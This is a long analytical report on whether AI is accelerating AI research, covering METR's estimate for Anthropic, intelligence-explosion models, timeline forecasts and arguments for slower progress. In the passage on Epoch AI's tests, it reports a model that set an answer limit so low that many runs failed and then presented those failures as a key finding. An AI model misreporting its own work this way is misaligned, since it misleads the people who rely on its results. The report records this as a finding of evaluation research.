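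The 80% figure is the weakest step in the public argument. Rodriguez says that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. That doesn't quite rule them out, because a new training method can change the pace for a long time without AI doing the research. Progress had already sped up once when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to those models. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It thinks AI's share has grown since then, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report.

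If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, it would be making progress 1.4 times as fast. That would still exceed the 1.15 to 1.3 times that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for this year.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones rested on hidden evidence. But much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and the METR team disagreed about it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

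That trust has some basis. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Its team also did not initially expect a large acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but nobody outside the two organisations can check. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and investors tend to like fast progress.

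Even the published figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The 1.4 figure may be too low, because leaving out rivals' unreleased models would make those companies look slower than they are. The estimate also depends on when one assumes the change began. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's own estimates gave an acceleration of 1.9 times if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it came with the next model, Opus 4.6.

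The comparison period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 ran at three-quarters of its normal rate, a doubling since then would bring it to only one and a half times normal.

The index also consists mainly of tasks that a computer or another AI can grade. Developers can most easily train a model on these tasks, and researchers can most safely leave an AI to do them alone. Given how far AI lags in judgement, Anthropic's models may well have improved twice as fast on tests but less than twice as fast at deciding which research to do.

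Some errors could instead lead to underestimates. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"), some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

AI is very likely contributing something to AI research, because test scores, code and staff reports all suggest that it is, and none of them depends entirely on the others. A speed-up of 1.7 times is a reasonable central guess, but anything from about 1.2 to somewhat over 2 would fit what METR was able to publish, and the evidence covers only one company.

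### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also noted METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

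McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a fair reason for hiding how the acceleration works, but a weaker one for hiding how large it is. Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

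That policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with two conditions described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the company has already crossed it.

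Anthropic's August Risk Report had said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. The report's comparison is stricter than the one Cotra describes. On METR's central figures, the total pace of progress has doubled, which meets the policy's first condition, but AI alone has increased the pace 1.7 times, which would fail a test that required AI alone to double it. Cotra's reading seems right if METR's comparison period was normal. If that period was unusually slow, Anthropic may still be short of the threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest earlier pace.

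By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, nearly four months before METR published its measurement.

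## How quickly could automated research lead to superintelligence?

If AI takes over AI research, superintelligence could follow within a year or two, or progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers become more productive faster than software improvements become harder to find, and published estimates disagree on this. Most of them leave out the computing power that experiments use, and including it makes a lasting acceleration less likely.

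### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

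The explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises alone. Suppose the first machine improves on its own design by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they add only about 21%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, later restated the question as how large a return a mind gets from investing its thinking in improving itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good on the same grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even fully automated research might not set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

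### When does the loop accelerate?

Economists usually study this with a model of invention that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each calculation, and *R* is research effort. The left-hand side is how fast efficiency rises. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

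The ratio *r* = λ/β decides whether progress keeps accelerating. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and ignore duplicated work for now. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one did. With twice the effort available per month, it therefore takes

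2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before, and if *r* is below 1, each is slower. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
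| 0.7 | 35% longer | Nearly 5 years | 18 years |

Ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If superintelligence needs that much improvement, its timing depends heavily on *r*. If it needs only three doublings, *r* matters much less, because they would take about 10 months at *r* = 1.5 and 17 months at *r* = 0.7. Even a loop that eventually slows down could therefore produce superintelligence quickly if AI were already close to it when the loop began.

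Duplicated work moderates both extremes. If doubling the number of researchers raises useful output by only about 40% (λ = 0.5), ten doublings take 25 months at *r* = 1.5 and about seven years at *r* = 0.7.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers mostly estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) measures efficiency by the cost of running language models. This efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

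Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of *r*. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought produced one with Daniel Eth and another with Tom Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* from computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025) covered several kinds of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
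|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the measurements behind them are poor. For the highest one, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. That count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a network design from computer vision that is used in language models. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, and the growth rates they give for these imply an *r* of about 0.96. Measuring the same field's effort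 differently therefore halves the estimate and brings it below 1. The second figure may be too low because it leaves out academic research, which contributed to the progress but probably grew more slowly.

A reader commenting on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes a similar complaint about other parts of their forecast. Half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and the reader worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better founded than they are.

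The standard model also treats the quality and number of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, and capability lets AI do research that previously needed people. Neither is enough alone, because the remaining human work limits the pace if only efficiency improves, and a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

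For a lasting acceleration, the returns to both capability and efficiency must be above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability, well above 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of random simulations covering the uncertainty in the data. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. Knowing the true rate of efficiency improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

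The capability estimate is uncertain because it relies on METR's time horizon and assumes that horizons at 50% and 80% success grow at the same rate. In OpenAI's figures for real research tasks, described earlier, the 80% horizon hardly grew. Putting that growth rate into Tadepalli's formula reduces the returns to capability from 3.45 to about 0.6. The 80% figures are rough, but if they are close to right, the need for human researchers could stop the acceleration even with very efficient software.

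Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better model helps AI research today. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been rising but has averaged about 9% since coding agents launched, so the feedback loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks it would need to be five to ten times as strong.

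Both calculations date from September, before METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress much faster. In both, the loop was then too weak to sustain itself, but the estimated shortfalls differ so much that neither calculation is a good guide to when the loop might become strong enough.

### Can better researchers make up for scarce chips?

The main objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and nearly all the rest on experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

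Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. If research output depends on computing power with an exponent of about two-thirds and on researchers with an exponent of one-third, adding researchers helps only a third as much as the simple model assumes. The effective *r* is then a third of the original estimate, so the original estimate has to exceed 3 before progress accelerates, and none of the central estimates in the table does. Greenblatt's rule from the previous section has an exponent of 0.55 for researchers, which lowers the required *r* to about 1.8. Only the estimate based on papers about language models is higher than that, and only slightly.

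Even this may be too generous, because the formula allows extra researchers to make up for missing chips indefinitely, though less and less efficiently. If experiments are strictly necessary, computing power will eventually limit the speed of progress, and no value of *r* would produce a lasting explosion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how well researchers can replace computing power at leading AI companies. Its main model suggests that they can do so easily. A second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, suggests that they can hardly do so at all. The data on wages and research computing power were too poor to settle which model is right.

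The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better software keeps reducing the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. But if researchers must test every important idea at full scale, each generation of experiments needs more computing power than the last. The earlier finding that the transformer helped far more in large training runs than in small ones suggests that full-scale tests are sometimes necessary.

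Better researchers can also get more out of limited chips by choosing more informative experiments and abandoning bad ones sooner. The leading companies' computing power will also probably keep growing quickly until about 2028. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, although this takes longer than improving software.

METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress within a year, which is some evidence against the objection. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how well it covered this one. The finding also concerns a company where people still direct the research and the supply of chips is growing, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if the amount of AI research rose a hundredfold and the number of chips didn't.

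Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods from small training runs carry over to large ones. These experiments would be more useful than another estimate from the same historical data, though only a few companies could afford to run the largest ones.

The parts of AI development that AI improves least might also hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as making existing code run faster. If a company uses half its computing power on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't, even cutting the first half to zero would only double the company's efficiency. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses most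 of the resources.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 that tries to combine all this. In the model, the number of experiments a company can run depends on its programmers, human or AI, and its computing power. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. What it learns makes its software more efficient, which raises effective compute. That gives the next AI better coding ability and research taste, and the loop repeats.

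The model uses an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which the group at first based entirely on METR's time horizon. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, which can change the predicted date enormously. In August the group therefore added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers.

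The group prefers uplift and explains it with a simple calculation. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so the group assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the excess must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the excess doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date would be November 2027.

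After coding is automated, the most important uncertainty is how much research taste improves with each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's December 2025 settings gave a 38% chance that better taste alone would be enough to produce an explosion. The median simulation took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland himself expected two years, and Kokotajlo one and a half, because they thought the model left out reasons for faster progress.

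### The November update

In November the group used METR's work to correct the model, which runs many simulations with different assumptions about the unknown quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. They compared the result with several simpler forecasts.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
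|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Extending the level of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

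Two of the methods give two dates each. For research taste, the date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. For uplift per point, the December date assumes that staff reports of their own productivity are accurate, and the July date assumes that AI was contributing almost nothing a year earlier. The group inferred the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from Davidson's model, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

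February 2027 is probably too early. Very few simulations had reached such a large speed-up by November, so the filter kept those with unusually aggressive assumptions. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with AI's poor judgement in METR's tests. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

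The simpler methods are more persuasive, particularly the one that extrapolates the trend in research taste. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from AI, and still gives a date of 2027 for automated research. A forecast of automated research in 2027 therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, although a forecast of superintelligence soon afterwards mostly does.

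But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use Anthropic data from the same few months. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. Cotra makes both points in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

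### From AI research to every other field

The AI Futures Model has to convert skill at AI research into skill at everything else to get from automated research to superintelligence. It assumes that AI must improve on a Superhuman AI Researcher by a certain amount to become a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It measures that amount in multiples of the gap between a median and a top human researcher, but nobody knows how many multiples it should be.

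Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why many people expect AI to go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months. AI research is convenient to automate first because computers can check code and AI companies already employ the experts who could teach the AI. Once it has automated that work, AI could create its own training material for other fields. It could also invent a way of learning that needs as few examples as people do. A small amount of human data or practical experience might then be enough for it to master a new profession.

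The weak point is that nobody has yet found the new way of learning. AI can already learn from its own attempts where a computer can check the results. One system mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who has won. No such check exists for a company's strategy or a diplomat's advice, and practice in a simulation helps only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

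Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to accelerate. An intelligence explosion could in theory make AI superhuman at programming, mathematics and other easily checked work while its judgement elsewhere improved at an ordinary pace. Current evidence points in that direction, since AI has done best at mathematics and worst at research tasks that require judgement.

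Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has a different reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. In *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that AI is getting better at many things at once instead of becoming superhuman at a few. He expects that in a few years it will reliably do tasks that used to work 1–5% of the time, but that the fields themselves will work much as before. This may be a good argument against a sudden jump in AI research, but it also weakens the case for a long gap afterwards. If abilities rise together, an AI that surpasses the best AI researchers will probably be close to the best people in many other fields.

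Lifland and colleagues expect a short gap, since they give roughly even odds that both milestones will arrive by the end of 2027. That forecast seems too confident for work whose results take years to judge. Progress in some fields will also depend on physical processes that take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that if new technology lagged research by a few years, a century's worth of progress in a decade would come later but still happen. A similar delay between automated AI research and superintelligence would be unsurprising, even if AI kept improving quickly.

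## Why do some researchers expect decades?

People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually rely on some mix of three claims. The first is that today's AI lacks a necessary ability, such as learning on the job or judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The second is that AI can't become superhuman at science or industry without physical experiments, which are slow. The third is that institutions take a long time to adopt even excellent tools.

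Of the reasons to expect decades, only an ability that AI still lacks would clearly delay superintelligence itself. Slow institutions would mainly delay its effects. The need for physical experiments would also mostly delay its effects, though in some fields it could limit AI's abilities too.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy the way earlier technologies did. They still consider it important, and compare it to the industrial revolution.

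In a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages in the development and adoption of AI. Researchers first improve the models, and companies then turn them into products such as coding agents. Early adopters work out how to use the products well. Finally, whole organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

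His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains took 40 years. They came when owners put power wherever they needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which also meant changing how they trained and hired workers.

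Narayanan concedes that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with less and less human help. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", partly because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The lecture is therefore a forecast about work and the economy, and it sets aside the event that Lifland and colleagues are forecasting. Someone could accept all of Narayanan's history of electricity and still expect superintelligence in a laboratory in 2028. The disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research.

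### Judgement in research

Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues tested this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August. They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The papers' authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

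The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and a $3,000 budget for running AI models, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were bad at deciding what to do next. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Within a day both had given up their most ambitious aims. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, and each spent less than half its budget. When AI review tools pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, the agents mostly added caveats.

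Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and they recruited some co-authors who disagree with them. One reader suggested that the software around the model caused some of the failures, such as the poor budgeting. If so, better software could fix those failures without a better model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

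But there is other evidence of poor judgement, including in newer models. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and found that the model overestimates how original small variations on existing work are. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study in which 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses and each typically led one piece of research. Reviewers who did not know which papers were written by humans rated the agents' work as more rigorous, but only 20% of it introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

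iXBT reports that humans at OpenAI still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training said humans had supplied all of them. A researcher working on the first stage of training said an AI agent had suggested important ideas. Another researcher thought they were still better than AI at choosing ideas but was not at all confident that this would last.

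### Epoch AI's own work

In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could do some of the tasks in his job. It failed all of them, although he predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI ran a larger test in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders checked the work against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees.

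Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the standards it meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

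Epoch AI tested newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

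This is good evidence that AI could not replace a small research group in autumn 2026, but weak evidence that replacing one will take decades. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between reports less than a month apart. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

### How much delay would a bottleneck cause?

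Kapoor and Narayanan accept that progress could be dramatic if the obstacles to automated research prove easy to remove, but if hard ones remain, the slowest part of the work will set the pace. They also expect obstacles that nobody has noticed yet, just as few people foresaw how much energy infrastructure data centers would need.

Suppose superintelligence would take another 20 years of research without AI's help, and AI makes part of that research 100 times faster but leaves the rest unchanged.

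| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 16 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 10 years |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 4 years |
| 95% | 17 times | 14 months |

A bottleneck therefore causes a delay of decades only if it covers most of the research, or if far more than 20 years of research remains. AI's judgement would also have to stay poor for a long time. Even with no further improvement, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimate for Anthropic would cut 20 years of research to about 12.

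Even if AI had excellent judgement, the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results might still slow progress. Phil Trammell argues in a July report, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that this might limit even millions of automated researchers. Some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

### Learning on the job

Current AI models mostly stop learning when training ends, whereas a new employee improves over months by learning from mistakes and picking up colleagues' preferences. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning, and Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that AI cannot replace most office workers without it. He gives the example of a video editor, who needs about six months to learn an employer's tastes.

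A related puzzle is why models need trillions of words to learn from, far more than any person sees. Patel, paraphrasing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, suggests that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built training exercises to learn Excel.

In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei agrees that the difference is real but guesses that it doesn't matter. People start life with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a model starts with random numbers, so its training has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood. Once trained, a model can also learn from its context, the text it is given, which can be a million tokens long. Amodei says the only obstacle to longer contexts is the computing needed to run the models.

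A million tokens is about 750,000 words. If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words each working day, a million tokens covers less than two months of a job, so a video editor's six months would not fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, bets, however, that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the editor's tasks if people spent six months helping it build up detailed notes. That would be useful, but it would still require months of human attention.

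Tests of whether AI learns from experience have so far given conflicting results. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported little evidence of such learning on a benchmark in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers over and over. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model, tested later, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. This suggests that AI can learn new rules quickly within a session, but whether it keeps those lessons from one session to the next is less settled.

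AI systems have recently gained other abilities they supposedly lacked, including solving the visual puzzles and writing the mathematical proofs described earlier. They also struggled with long projects, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days to write a working operating system from scratch. Patel himself has since moved to short timelines.

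So an ability that AI lacks now is poor evidence that AI will always lack it. But this record is somewhat skewed in AI's favor, because most of the abilities that AI gained quickly produce work that a computer can check. Amodei gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and one of his doubts is about work that is hard to verify.

### Steven Byrnes and a different kind of AI

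Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, both expects and fears a change in the kind of AI that people build. In Shapira's interview *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he describes his work on "brain-like" AI, which would use the methods by which human brains invent technologies and start companies from scratch. Somebody might reverse-engineer or reinvent these methods. He pays little attention to language models and thinks reinforcement learning, which he calls a forgotten backwater of the field, may become much more important.

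If he is right that language models are not the final kind of AI, their progress is weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive. Their scores could keep rising for years without leading to it, so it could arrive late. But a small group could also find the missing method next year, and no one could predict that from today's trends.

Progress after such a discovery could be very fast because the computers already exist. Based on two estimates given earlier, the largest training run of 2026 uses about 1,300 times as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. The brain figure could be badly wrong, and the first brain-like program would probably waste most of its computing power. Still, its developers would not have to wait a decade for new chips, as the developers of language models did.

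Byrnes's view therefore fits neither side of the debate well. Someone who finds it plausible should spread their forecast over more years, including some very early ones, and take little reassurance if language models stop improving.

### Physical experiments

An AI could design drugs better than any chemist and still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. It would already be superintelligent by this report's definition, which concerns cognitive tasks. So in most cases, physical experiments delay the benefits of superintelligence rather than its arrival.

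AI progress could take longer if AI has to learn from the results of its actions in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to drive in real traffic and make mistakes there before they improve. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults. The same could be true of AI that runs a factory or advises a government.

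Many copies of an AI can gather experience at once. A million copies working for one day would accumulate about 2,700 years of experience, if their developer could collect the results and train on them. This would greatly help with common tasks that finish quickly, but it would not shorten an experiment that takes ten years.

How much this matters depends on whether AI can be made to learn from as few examples as people do. If it can't, it will run out of data in the fields where data are slow to produce.

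AI is also getting better at physical work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's hope that such skills will speed up laboratory research. Robots can prepare experiments around the clock, but researchers will still have to wait for cells to grow.

### Slow institutions

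Narayanan's adoption figures show that many people can use AI without using it much. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The slides estimate the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes each hour of use about a quarter more productive.

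Those figures are probably out of date. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and more than $9 billion in 2025, and it has grown severalfold again this year. Companies adopted electricity much more slowly, though paying for a tool is much easier than reorganizing a firm around it.

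Patel doubts that slow adoption explains much. He argues that hiring a person is more trouble than starting to use an AI, so employers would rush to buy an AI that could do a whole job. He calls appeals to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for what models still can't do. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, people would still automate most current digital office tasks over the next ten years.

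Patel and Mowshowitz each have part of the answer. Hong and colleagues explain that when AI does two-thirds of a task properly, someone still has to find and fix the rest, so an employer gains little until AI is good enough to be given the whole task. That supports Patel. But most people also make little use of what AI can already do, which supports Mowshowitz.

Even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly, AI companies can still use it to build better AI, and they have adopted it very quickly. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents so much that the usage would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Weak demand from other customers would slow AI companies only indirectly, by leaving them less money for chips after 2028.

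### What would count as evidence by 2028?

The end of 2028 will be a good time to check the slow view, because computing power will probably grow quickly until about then. If AI still has the same weaknesses after two more years of that growth, further growth is less likely to remove them.

The best evidence for the slow view would be AI that keeps improving at tasks a computer can check while people still supply the main ideas for new models. In that case, reviewers would still reject agents' papers in repeats of Kapoor and Narayanan's test, and Epoch AI's staff would still have to redo the models' research designs. Models would play an unfamiliar game about as badly on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. At OpenAI, the research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time would still take a person well under an hour. If OpenAI's researchers instead credited agents with most of the important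 ideas, the claim that AI lacks research judgement would be hard to defend.

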